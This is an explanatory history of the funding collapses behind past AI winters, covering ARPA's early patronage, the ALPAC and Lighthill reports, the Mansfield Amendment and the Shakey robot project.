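# Funding collapses in past AI winters and their effect on research progress

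## Who paid for early AI research, and what "AI winter" means

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence research, and interest in it, fall sharply. Histories of the field usually count two, one from 1974 to 1980 and one from 1987 into the 1990s, although historians dispute whether the first qualifies. The largest funder of American AI research across those decades was the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which added "Defense" to its name in the early 1970s and became DARPA. Most of this history depends on what DARPA and a few smaller funders wanted from the research they funded.

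### Symbols, networks and expensive machines

Most of the money went to symbolic AI, programs that reason by applying explicit rules to symbols. An early example, the Logic Theorist of 1956, proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw wrote it at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the US Air Force had set up. Such a program stores statements as lists of symbols, applies rules that turn one statement into another, and searches the results for the target theorem. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the search, a problem called combinatorial explosion. With ten choices at every step, a ten-step proof is one path among ten billion. Newell and Simon therefore relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that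 shorten the search but sometimes miss the answer.

A neural network works without such rules. It consists of simple connected units, each of which adds up the signals that reach it, weighted by the strength of each connection, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Training sets these strengths by running the network on many examples and adjusting them slightly when it gives a wrong answer. Researchers also call this approach connectionism. Its best-known early product was Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, developed in a university laboratory with US Navy funding. But the founders of the three leading American AI laboratories (Newell, Simon, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky) all preferred symbols, as the historian Thomas Haigh pointed out in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM).

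Either way, the work needed a computer, which in the 1950s cost more than any research group could afford. *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a student history of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gives the price of an IBM 709 in 1957 as $3 million. MIT got its first large IBM machine as a gift, but could use it for only one eight-hour shift in three. Programmers handed punched cards to an operator and came back later for the results, a system called batch processing. This suited a physicist with a long calculation but was hopeless for AI, where nobody knew in advance what a program would do. Jerome Saltzer, an MIT computer scientist, told the students that an AI programmer needed a dozen exchanges with the machine an hour, while batch processing allowed about one a day.

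AI researchers therefore wanted their own machines, with a lot of memory. Minsky's group later paid about $400,000 for a memory unit of roughly one megabyte. McCarthy moved from MIT to Stanford in 1962. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989), he said that the computer he wanted there cost about as much as thirty years of one person's work, and that he set up a large project partly to get it.

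### From a summer grant to Project MAC

The first grant for research under the name "artificial intelligence" was a small one from a charity. In 1955 McCarthy, then at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on thinking machines. The foundation's officers were sceptical and pressed him to widen the list of participants, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing. They then gave $7,500, mainly for the academics' salaries and expenses, while companies paid their own staff.

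The armed forces were already paying for related work. Newell had come to computers by simulating radar screens for RAND's studies of air-defence crews. In *An Interview with Allen Newell* (Norberg, 1991), he said that a seminar in November 1954 convinced him in a single afternoon that computers could process symbols of any kind. The Air Force then paid for nearly all of the Logic Theorist, including the computer. It and the Office of Naval Research also funded most of Newell and Simon's work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology (now Carnegie Mellon University) until the early 1960s. The military funded other fields too. Haigh notes that military agencies supplied about 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s.

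The sums were modest and the procedure was casual. McCarthy recalled that he and Minsky met Jerome Wiesner, who ran MIT's military-funded electronics laboratory, in a corridor in 1958 and asked for a room, a keypunch and two programmers. Wiesner offered six graduate students as well, because his laboratory had promised to support six mathematicians and had no idea what to do with them. (The National Research Council puts the start of the project in 1957.)

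IBM might have become a second patron. It sent researchers to Dartmouth and later hired a physicist, Herbert Gelernter, to write a program that proved geometry theorems. But by McCarthy's account, the company purged AI in 1959, partly because its managers thought that talk of machines as clever as people was bad for its image. McCarthy was not a neutral witness to the motive, since he had been a consultant on the geometry program and called the opponents "villains". The withdrawal itself is clear enough. The National Research Council mentions an internal report from about 1960 that strongly opposed broad support for AI, though a little work on chess and checkers continued. McCarthy dated IBM's official return to AI to 1983.

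ARPA changed the scale of funding. In 1962 the agency opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who believed that people should work with computers interactively. Chiou and colleagues write that other government programmes typically gave a research project tens of thousands of dollars, while ARPA was ready to spend millions.

Project MAC began at MIT in 1963 with $2.2 million from ARPA, which came with few specific objectives. The project worked mainly on time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Its initials stood for both "Multiple-Access Computer" and "Machine-Aided Cognition", and the second name covered AI. ARPA usually let a project's director divide the money, but here it guaranteed Minsky's AI group a third. The National Research Council gives the annual budget as $2.3 million, so the group received about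 $770,000 a year, roughly a hundred times the Dartmouth grant.

ARPA also funded three laboratories besides MIT. Carnegie was one, though Haigh thinks it did not draw money on the same scale until the 1970s. Stanford became another after McCarthy arrived. The third was the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a nearby contract-research organisation that opened an AI centre in 1966 and began building a mobile robot called Shakey. Haigh writes that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, with most of the money going to MIT and Stanford.

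It chose these groups without formal competitive review. When McCarthy first applied from Stanford, for example, Licklider hesitated because the two had been close when they both worked at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research company in Massachusetts. McCarthy suggested sending the proposal to outside reviewers, but Licklider never did, and eventually gave him a small contract. After that, McCarthy said, the agency sometimes granted less than he asked for but never criticised or tried to steer what he did with the money. The circle was small enough for people to move between awarding grants and receiving them. The career summary in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita, 2003) shows that Licklider ran IPTO from 1962 to 1964, directed Project MAC from 1967 to 1970, and returned to IPTO in 1974.

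By modern standards this looks like favouritism. The University of Texas at Austin, for example, had an early interest in AI but, as far as McCarthy knew, never received ARPA money for it. The method also had advantages. Norberg (1997), in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, credits IPTO's success to technically able managers with unusual freedom, who could approve a project quickly and then support risky work for years. He judged that AI research "virtually owes its progress" to IPTO.

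### What made the field fragile

The same arrangement left AI vulnerable to funding cuts. Haigh gives three reasons: the early work was concentrated in a few well-connected laboratories, it depended on large and costly computers, and for decades it yielded no technology with clear commercial potential. The third probably mattered most. AI had almost nothing to sell, so it could not easily replace a lost sponsor with other customers, and its leaders had to persuade a few rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to replace people in any function in an organisation in much less than 25 years. Forecasts like that helped to win support, but a later official could also check them against results.

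There were few other sources of money. Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre, paid for work on automated theorem proving, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had Air Force funds. McCarthy said that these efforts usually involved two or three people with no computer of their own, and that neither institution funded outsiders. The National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of university science, at first treated computers as equipment for physicists and chemists. McCarthy could not be sure that nobody else would have paid for his laboratory, because ARPA was the only source he had ever asked. This weakens his evidence, but it also suggests that a favoured laboratory had little reason to look elsewhere.

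The funding terms had another weakness. Researchers felt free to follow their curiosity, but Licklider had justified AI to the Defense Department as a key to better command-and-control systems, which officers use to direct forces. This military purpose was documented from the start, but hardly anyone enforced it for about a decade.

### "The Dark Ages of AI"

The phrase "AI winter" dates from a boom. In 1984, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held its annual meeting in Austin, Texas, companies were hiring anyone with a few months' experience in the field and the conference had begun to resemble a trade fair. Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, chaired a panel there on whether it could last. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, published the discussion. McDermott opened by describing a "deep unease" among researchers who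 had been in AI for more than about four years, and he asked the audience to imagine the worst that could happen over the next five:

- DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, a large new effort to put AI into military systems, collapses because its autonomous vehicles do not work.
- Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state-backed attempt to build a new kind of computer, comes to nothing, and the Japanese government drops computing at once.
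- All the start-ups fail.
- Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and every other large company lose interest.
- In the backlash, nobody can raise money for anything connected with AI.
- Researchers hurry to give their projects new names.

McDermott said some people already called this the "AI Winter", so he did not coin the term. It alluded to nuclear winter, the global cooling that some scientists of the time expected to follow a nuclear war. He did not think an AI winter, or even a milder version of it, was very likely, but he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public to keep it unlikely.

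The panelists disagreed about whether disappointment ends funding. Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought that the press and the public were irrelevant and that big business was the danger. Large firms were setting up AI groups with staff who had little training in the subject. Schank predicted that when those groups failed to deliver, company presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, bypassing the ARPA officials who understood the research. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted this reasoning. He argued that customers who discover they were wrong to believe, for example, that building an AI system is easy or that a finished one never makes errors become better informed and do not necessarily give up on AI. He expected support to continue as long as a reasonable share of projects proved useful. Ron Ohlander of DARPA foresaw a shakeout among the makers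 of AI hardware and software, but he thought that government funding, once started, tended to continue.

In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a Communications of the ACM column that revisits the panel, Haigh wrote that by the end of the decade the catastrophe was under way just as McDermott had described. That slightly oversimplifies what happened, because Haigh also reports in the column that DARPA's speech-recognition work went well and that AI teaching and research were probably more resilient than the drop in public discussion suggests.

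### Four things that can fall

Accounts of the AI winters differ on their dates. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, places the first between the mid-1970s and 1980 and the second between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s. Haigh rejects the first winter, partly because the research community grew during those years, and says the second lasted two decades. Part of the disagreement arises because "winter" can mean less money, fewer researchers, less public attention or slower technical progress, which need not occur together.

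A funder can keep a budget steady but attach new conditions to it, or announce a new policy and keep paying the same people, so changes in funding are harder to measure than they seem. McCarthy thought that the work ARPA supported changed much less over the years than ARPA's official doctrines did. The number of researchers can also change independently of funding. At the 1984 panel, Schank reported a conversation with an ARPA representative who had more money for scientific research than there were scientists to take it.

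Public attention is a poor guide to either. Haigh's counts of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English-language books stop growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, when ARPA's support was most generous. Renaming, the last item on McDermott's list, can also distort such counts. Senator describes researchers in a winter writing proposals with terms like "decision support" or "machine intelligence" in place of "AI", so use of the term can fall faster than the amount of research.

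Technical progress is the hardest of the four to measure, and it does not always rise and fall with funding. DARPA ended a five-year programme on speech recognition in the 1970s, but IBM and other companies continued the research. In 1984, when funding was plentiful, Schank complained that fewer and fewer people were working on the hard problems because it was easier to join a start-up and build products.

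## Two critical reviews: the ALPAC report of 1966 and the Lighthill report of 1973

Historians often blame two official reviews for the first large losses of support for AI research, although American and British officials already had doubts before they asked for the reviews. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found no practical case for machine translation, and substantial American funding for it stopped for about twenty years. In 1973 the Science Research Council (SRC), the main British funder of university science, published a survey in which the mathematician James Lighthill described the central part of AI as failing.

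### ALPAC and the cost of a translation

American agencies paid for machine translation mainly because they wanted to read Soviet science. By October 1963, the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had supported it for about a decade. That month, the foundation's director asked the National Academy of Sciences, on behalf of all three, to form an expert committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included linguists, a psychologist and the AI researcher Alan Perlis. According to Hutchins's retrospective *ALPAC* (1996), two other members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

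The systems of the time looked up Russian words in a stored dictionary and used grammatical rules to arrange the English. They often failed on words with several meanings. In the samples the committee printed, one program translated the Russian *luk* as "onion/bow", leaving the reader to choose. Another translated the Russian name for guinea pigs literally, as "maritime piglets". To get a usable text, an agency had to employ a posteditor to correct the output.

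ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) accepted two grounds for public support: scientific interest relevant to the agency's mission, or a clear promise of cheaper or better translation. It found that the agencies had mostly paid for the second, so it compared the machines with human translators. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which ran the main American system, spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words on postedited machine translation. Government staff translators cost $40 and outside contractors $33. The cheapest supplier was the Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelancers and charged $16 per 1,000 English words. English usually needs more words than Russian, so the office's real price advantage was a little smaller. Machine translation was also slow, because documents queued for correction and printing. The Air Force averaged 109 days per document,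 while the Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

ALPAC judged translation quality partly from a 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research, which tested readers on the same Russian documents in different translations. The table shows how much worse readers did with the machine translations than with a human translation.

| Subject | Version | Less accurate by | Slower by | Comprehension lower by |
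|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Raw machine output | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics | Postedited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences | Raw machine output | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences | Postedited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

In the earth sciences, a posteditor's work hardly improved comprehension at all.

The committee also found no shortage of translators that machines could relieve. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Even J.C.R. Licklider, who had headed ARPA's computing office and was by then at IBM, said he would not advise his company to open a machine-translation service.

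Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor but thinks some of the comparisons were unfair. ALPAC compared the four samples, which came from programs working on unprepared scientific text, with sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the older ones were more readable. But the 1954 program was built to translate only a small, fixed set of sentences, and two of the four later systems were still prototypes. The committee also considered only Russian documents and the needs of American scientists and agencies, although companies elsewhere might have wanted other languages. ALPAC estimated that human translation was cheaper than raw machine output if more than 20 people were going to read a document, because each reader of the raw version lost time. Machine translation could therefore still make sense for a report with few readers.

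### How much money machine translation lost

ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins concluded from the committee's own accounts that American research on machine translation had probably received $12–13 million. The larger figure included $1.36 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that was not directly about translation, $101,250 for a group in Cambridge, England, and $59,000 for ALPAC itself. It also included $11.9 million from the armed services with no recipients listed, and much of the Air Force's share probably went on computer equipment. The yearly average was therefore between $1.2 million and $2 million, less than ARPA was spending on Project MAC alone.

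Funding had started to fall before the report came out. Nelson (1967), writing in the journal *Science*, observed that the sponsoring agencies had been growing more pessimistic, and cutting their spending, for four or five years. The projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticised by name, had received nothing since 1963. On the other side of 1966, Wayne State University kept its project going until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. ALPAC seems to have confirmed a decision that many officials had already reached, and then made it very hard to reverse. According to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the National Science Foundation paid machine translation no further attention until 1985, when it co-sponsored a conference. Hutchins recalls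 that for years an interest in the subject was almost shameful. (Its return owed much to statistical methods.)

The committee wanted research on language to continue. It thought attempts at machine translation had taught linguists a great deal, for example by exposing how many ordinary sentences have more than one possible grammatical structure. Before publication, some people at the Academy feared that agencies would also take the report as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, so Pierce added a recommendation to spend $2.5–3 million a year on it at four or five centres. That was more than the average yearly spending on machine translation, but the public and other scientists instead remembered that machine translation had failed.

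### Why the Science Research Council turned to Lighthill

Lighthill cited the Academy's "careful review" when he dismissed machine translation six years later. His own report was commissioned because of a problem at the University of Edinburgh, which had the largest British AI group. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, had started a small research unit there in a flat in 1963. In 1966 he persuaded Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who were planning a brain research institute, to join him in a new Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. Michie wanted to work out how to build intelligent robots, while the other two hoped that computer models would explain the mind.

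They quarrelled from the start, according to Jim Howe's recollections in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007). Howe took over Gregory's group when Gregory left in 1970 and later headed the department. The university reorganised the department into a school with a steering committee, but this did not help. At one point it considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out altogether, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Howe presents the SRC's decision to call in Lighthill as a direct reaction to this discord.

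The SRC had other motives too. It had helped fund the Edinburgh department with a sizable grant, and according to the Royal Society's account, it was worried by the early 1970s that British AI was not delivering what researchers had promised. Grant applications were increasing, and they came from so many disciplines that the council wanted a view of the whole field. Edinburgh was also pressing for a DEC-10, the American computer that most US researchers in the field used, and a refusal would have been awkward without an outside opinion to support it.

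Lighthill was a famous specialist in fluid dynamics at Cambridge. The SRC presented his lack of experience in AI as a guarantee that he would be unbiased, but the historian Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from correspondence that the council had given him a preliminary steer. Lighthill had no stake in Edinburgh's quarrels, but he did have strong views on open-ended research. Agar argues that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He had once held back a pioneering paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for designers of aircraft engines, and he had later directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre.

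Lighthill spent about two months reading and corresponding. He claimed expenses for 39 days at £12.60 each, or £491.40. The SRC printed the survey, dated July 1972, with four replies early the next year as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). He called it a "highly personal view" by a lay person, and tentatively speculated that men built robots to make up for being unable to bear children. The published version left out his comments on specific British research. It contained no costed recommendations and no cuts, although some readers know it as the document that cut British AI.

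### Automation, brain studies and the "bridge"

Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines that replace people for a practical purpose such as reading print, recognising speech or proving theorems. Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system, which biologists and psychologists could test against experiments. Category B, the "bridge" between them, consisted mainly of building robots. He used "robot" broadly to mean any device or program that imitates human abilities, such as playing chess or stacking blocks on a table, without doing a useful job.

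Lighthill found respectable if disappointing progress in both automation and brain studies. He compared automation with ordinary engineering, a demanding standard. A British company, for example, had used conventional control methods to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and had convinced the regulator that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. Among the AI programs in this category, DENDRAL impressed him most. It worked out the structure of chemical compounds from the output of a mass spectrometer, and he attributed its success to the large amount of chemical knowledge its designers had built into it. General-purpose problem-solving programs had done much worse.

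Lighthill judged the bridge far more harshly. Robots needed a great deal of computer time to tell a few simple objects apart, and their hand-eye coordination was poor. He made a partial exception for Terry Winograd's doctoral work at MIT. Winograd's program could hold a typed conversation about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, follow instructions to move them, and query instructions that were ambiguous or impossible. Lighthill admired it but pointed out that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about this tiny world, and he doubted that the method would extend to a larger one.

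Lighthill's classification mattered for funding because he thought only the bridge category made AI a single field. Without it, he saw so little overlap between automation and brain studies that he would have treated them separately in grants and university departments. Automation researchers would then work with control engineers, and modellers of the brain with psychologists and neurobiologists. A group like Edinburgh's, which existed to bring the two together, would have no special claim to support. He expected AI to split this way over the next 25 years, and predicted that the bridge category would lose prestige and then money.

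### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause for the disappointments, which was that researchers had not appreciated the implications of combinatorial explosion. Newell and Simon had already encountered this problem in the Logic Theorist. If a player in a board game always has 30 legal moves, which is roughly true of chess, looking one move ahead produces 30 positions. Each of those leads to 30 more, so looking *d* moves ahead (counting both players' moves) produces 30<sup>*d*</sup> positions. The table compares a full search with one that considers only the five most promising moves each time, for a computer that examines 1,000 positions a second.

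| Moves ahead | Positions, all 30 moves | Time | Positions, best 5 moves | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 0.9 seconds | 25 | 0.03 seconds |
| 4 | 810,000 | 13.5 minutes | 625 | 0.6 seconds |
| 6 | 729 million | 8.4 days | 15,625 | 16 seconds |
| 8 | 656 billion | 21 years | 390,625 | 6.5 minutes |

A computer 900 times faster could search only two moves further ahead in the same time. Lighthill therefore thought that better hardware would not rescue general methods. Examining only promising moves helps far more, because it reduces the factor by which the search grows at every step. But the program needs a rule for recognising them, and in chess that rule came from human players. Lighthill concluded that the intelligence in such a program was human and that the machine contributed only speed and reliability.

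The mathematics is right, but it does not show that every reduction in the search depends on human expertise. A chess program can also stop examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already examined. Alpha-beta pruning, as this is called, was in use well before 1972 and always gives the same answer as the full search. If the program tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 54,000 positions to look six moves ahead, instead of 729 million. The number of positions still grows exponentially with depth, though, and a program needs some knowledge of the game to try good moves early.

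### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, wrote the first and longest reply. He accepted the rough division into three areas and agreed that automation and brain studies deserved support, but he objected to the definition of the bridge. Lighthill had described it as borrowing its ideas from the other two areas and justified it mainly by what it contributed to them, which made it look secondary from the outset. Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic research", aimed at finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour and describing them formally. He doubted that the other two areas could flourish without it.

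McCarthy made a similar point in a review published in 1974. He wrote that if the three categories are taken seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". McCarthy saw AI mainly as the study of how problems can be represented and solved, whether or not the result had an application or resembled a brain, and Lighthill's scheme had no category for such work.

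Michie attacked Lighthill as well as his report. He was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill was unqualified, had worked too hastily and had not consulted enough AI experts, especially abroad. The charge of haste is fair, but the complaint about foreign experts is weaker, because Lighthill's list of about fifty people whose work or advice he had used included McCarthy, Minsky and Winograd. Agar points out that Michie had himself drawn the field as a dumbbell in a survey of British computing for the SRC in the mid-1960s, with advanced computing and automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a "bridge" with a question mark between them. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

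The other two replies were friendlier to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with him. Longuet-Higgins, Michie's colleague and opponent at Edinburgh, also thought AI was justified mainly by what it could reveal about human thought, and complained only that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. The SRC therefore faced a divided field. In May 1973, Nils Nilsson of SRI and ten other American researchers wrote to Brian Flowers, the council's chairman. In June, the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill and three of his critics, Michie, Gregory and McCarthy. Flowers was to chair a group that included Lighthill, Needham and Sutherland but nobody from Edinburgh.

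### How well the criticisms held up

Lighthill looked 25 years ahead and refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, so the fairest test of his predictions is what had happened by about 1997. He was right about general-purpose intelligence. Scientists had written to him predicting an all-purpose machine intelligence with human-scale knowledge in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000, but neither existed by those dates. He was also right that programs of the 1970s and 1980s would do best when they contained detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, and that Winograd's method would be hard to extend beyond its blocks.

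Lighthill's predictions about particular tasks were less accurate. He considered handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", but by the 1990s neural networks were reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques. He thought that a machine could learn to recognise only a tiny spoken vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and called large spending on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". Commercial dictation programs with vocabularies of many thousands of words were on sale within the 25 years his forecast covered. In 1972 the best chess programs played like good English county players, and masters beat them easily. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997, using very fast search and an evaluation function that drew heavily on human expertise. This fits Lighthill's account of how chess programs worked, but not his pessimism about their future.

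Part of the mistake was to treat learning as another search through combinations. A neural network or a statistical speech recogniser learns by small adjustments, so it can find a useful solution while leaving nearly all the possible rules untested. This avoids combinatorial explosion in many of the tasks that Lighthill thought hopeless, though not in every task. However, Lighthill discussed neural networks under brain studies, the category he wanted to support, and saw a real role for speculative work on how they might classify and generalise. General-purpose systems, which appeared well after 2000, came from that line of research.

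The case against the bridge was the weakest part of the survey. Lighthill praised the programming languages that had come out of AI, including those that manage lists automatically or back up and try another route when one fails, but he counted them as spin-off from automation and related work. He credited Winograd's program mainly to the study of human language, and he expected any useful robots to join one of the other two categories. Because he credited its successes to other categories, basic research could hardly have passed his test. Michie's work was also less remote from industry than the label suggested. By 1973 Edinburgh's robot Freddy II could assemble objects from a heap of parts, and Lighthill thought assembly was one of the most promising areas of automation. Michie and Howe had also founded a company in 1969 to sell their programming language, POP-2.

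### British AI after 1973

The clearest consequences were at Edinburgh. A university committee under Norman Feather reviewed AI there and reported in 1974. It kept the subject but replaced the school with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence, headed by Bernard Meltzer, who worked on automated reasoning. Michie got a separate research unit outside the department, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. The old quarrels were reason enough for a reorganisation, but Lighthill took some of the credit. In a letter of November 1982, he said the atmosphere his report created had allowed the university to let the main AI work go ahead "while Michie moved to the sidelines", which he thought had helped Edinburgh to flourish. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie called the outcome a "shotgun divorce" between the part of AI concerned with the mind and the part concerned with engineering.

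Local resentment had made this easier. In a 1982 study of the field, which Agar draws on, the sociologist James Fleck found that other departments at Edinburgh disliked the AI group's publicity and its freedom from the heavy teaching loads they carried. The new department began teaching undergraduates in 1974–75 and offered its first joint degree, with linguistics, in 1982.

The AI group at Aberdeen closed, and some researchers took jobs abroad. But AI grew at Sussex and Essex over the same years, and Edinburgh produced some 250 publications between 1975 and 1980. Edinburgh's best-known product was David Warren's Edinburgh Prolog, a version of a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof that answers a question. Edinburgh Prolog strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project in the 1980s. Alan Bundy, also at Edinburgh, worked on the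 problem that Lighthill had emphasised. His programs for solving mathematical problems used a second set of rules to decide which step to try next, so they did not have to explore every possibility.

Howe nevertheless describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics, which lasted a decade and spread to a lesser extent to the United States, where DARPA officials also took note. The archive introduction to Lighthill and colleagues uses almost the same words, so the two should probably count as one source. Fleck concluded instead that resources moved from some groups and subjects to others, with no plain cut across the field. Yearly totals of SRC grants for AI would help settle this, but Howe counts staff, courses and research achievements, not money.

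The two accounts are partly compatible. A funder can lose confidence in robots and general problem solving but keep paying for automated reasoning or psychology, and a researcher who had wanted to build robots would have experienced that as a collapse. The case for a general collapse in output is weak, but the evidence for lost growth is stronger, because Edinburgh's department still had only four academic staff in the early 1980s, when American companies and universities were hiring quickly.

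### The return of support in 1982–83

British officials changed their minds about AI when expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, began to have practical uses. In September 1982 the SRC, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a new label for much of what people had previously called AI. The council accepted the findings, which became part of the Alvey programme, a government scheme launched in 1983 for joint computing research by British companies and universities.

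Needham, who had supported Lighthill ten years earlier, also helped to reverse the policy. In October 1982 he and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a report on British AI research that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Alvey and related funds helped the department increase its academic staff from 4 to 15 and paid for work on robotics, knowledge-based systems, mathematical reasoning and language processing. Alvey also provided major funding over five years for Edinburgh's Centre for Speech Technology Research, founded in 1984, to demonstrate that a computer could recognise continuous speech as a person talked.

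## DARPA's new terms in the 1970s

DARPA abandoned some AI work in the 1970s, especially on robots and speech, but the larger change was in the conditions it attached to its funding. In the 1960s a laboratory director could spend an ARPA grant on almost any problem that looked interesting. By the late 1970s DARPA wanted a stated military use, a schedule and results it could test. This shift began several years before the Lighthill report, though American researchers who remember a first collapse in AI funding usually date it to about 1974.

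### A separate budget for AI

Lawrence Roberts, who became director of IPTO in 1969, gave AI its own formal programme, divided into subprogrammes. Until then, much of the AI money had been inside larger projects such as Project MAC, where few people outside IPTO would have noticed it. Roberts now had to justify a separate budget line to the Defense Department, the White House and Congress. According to the National Research Council, his office began asking for interim reports and more tangible results. Researchers felt constrained, and the council thinks they were to some extent. Some members of Congress also questioned why the military was paying for programs that played chess and checkers.

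ARPA's leaders had already started to move in this direction. The agency's director told a House committee in 1970 that he and his deputy had examined every project in late 1967 and early 1968, and had tried to steer those with little military value towards defence. His testimony appears in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a review by the General Accounting Office, which audited government spending for Congress. He had an obvious reason to say that ARPA had acted before anyone forced it to, though he did give specific dates.

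### The Mansfield Amendment

During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the armed forces had too much influence over university science. Senator Mike Mansfield responded with a clause in the annual defence authorisation act, *Public Law 91-121*. Section 203 of the act, which became law on 19 November 1969, barred the Defense Department from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Some histories, including Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM, date the clause to 1973, but the text of the act confirms the 1969 date.

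The strict wording covered only money authorised by that act, for the fiscal year that ended in June 1970. The following year's act, the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970), replaced it on 7 October 1970 with a much weaker test. A project now needed only to have, in the Secretary of Defense's opinion, a "potential relationship" to a military function. This version applied to the department's research money under any act and had no end date. Congress added that the government should spend more on basic research, with a larger share going through the National Science Foundation.

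While the strict version was in force, the Defense Department told its agencies to review all their research and stop anything that failed the test. GAO collected the results of the reviews of basic research.

| Agency | Projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | 1970 funds for disqualified projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 (4%) | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 (9%) | $4.6 million |
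| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 (8%) | $3.9 million |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0 |
| ARPA | about 400 | 0 | 0 |

The Navy dropped a 14-year-old project on preventing tooth decay, and the Air Force stopped paying for a swan migration study meant to reduce collisions with aircraft. The disqualified projects accounted for about 2% of the department's basic research money that year. GAO pointed out that this figure understates the loss, because many of the projects had run for years and would probably have continued.

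ARPA kept all of its projects. Nobody had defined a "direct and apparent" relationship, and officials in the armed services told GAO that the right phrases could make nearly any project sound relevant. Officials also disagreed about which projects qualified. The Navy's first reviewers, for example, rejected five of 200 projects in general physics, while their superiors rejected 47. ARPA interpreted the law more broadly than any of the services. GAO doubted some of its choices, such as a $9.6 million project to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, which seemed a better fit for the National Science Foundation.

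The amendment required ARPA to write down the military purpose of each of its AI projects, though it did not directly end any of them. From January 1970, every request for a new or extended project had to include a section on its relevance to defence. Licklider had argued in general terms that AI would improve command and control, but his successors had to make a specific case for each project, which a less sympathetic director could later check.

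The National Research Council nevertheless says that the amendment quickly reduced some of the military's support for basic research, and that several of the Defense Department's computer science programmes moved to the National Science Foundation. This fits GAO's figures if most of the immediate losses fell on research funded by the armed services. Computer scientists whose programmes moved had a new sponsor but did not necessarily receive less money.

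### Shakey and the American Study Group

SRI's robot Shakey was the best-known American project to lose its funding in this period. SRI had proposed to develop machines that could collect and transmit information in a hostile environment, so the project had a military purpose from the start. But the robot it built, which had wheels and a camera, moved slowly around a few specially prepared rooms and pushed large blocks.

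Much of Shakey's value was in its software. Its planning program, STRIPS, described the rooms as a set of logical statements, such as which block was in which room. For each action, it stored the conditions required beforehand and the statements the action would make true or false. To move a block into another room, the program looked for an action that would produce that result, checked which of the action's conditions were unmet, then looked for other actions to meet them. Researchers used this way of describing actions for decades. But a sponsor who wanted a battlefield scout could see only a slow machine in a tidy room. The National Research Council says that SRI's programme attracted heavy criticism once its funder's expectations had changed.

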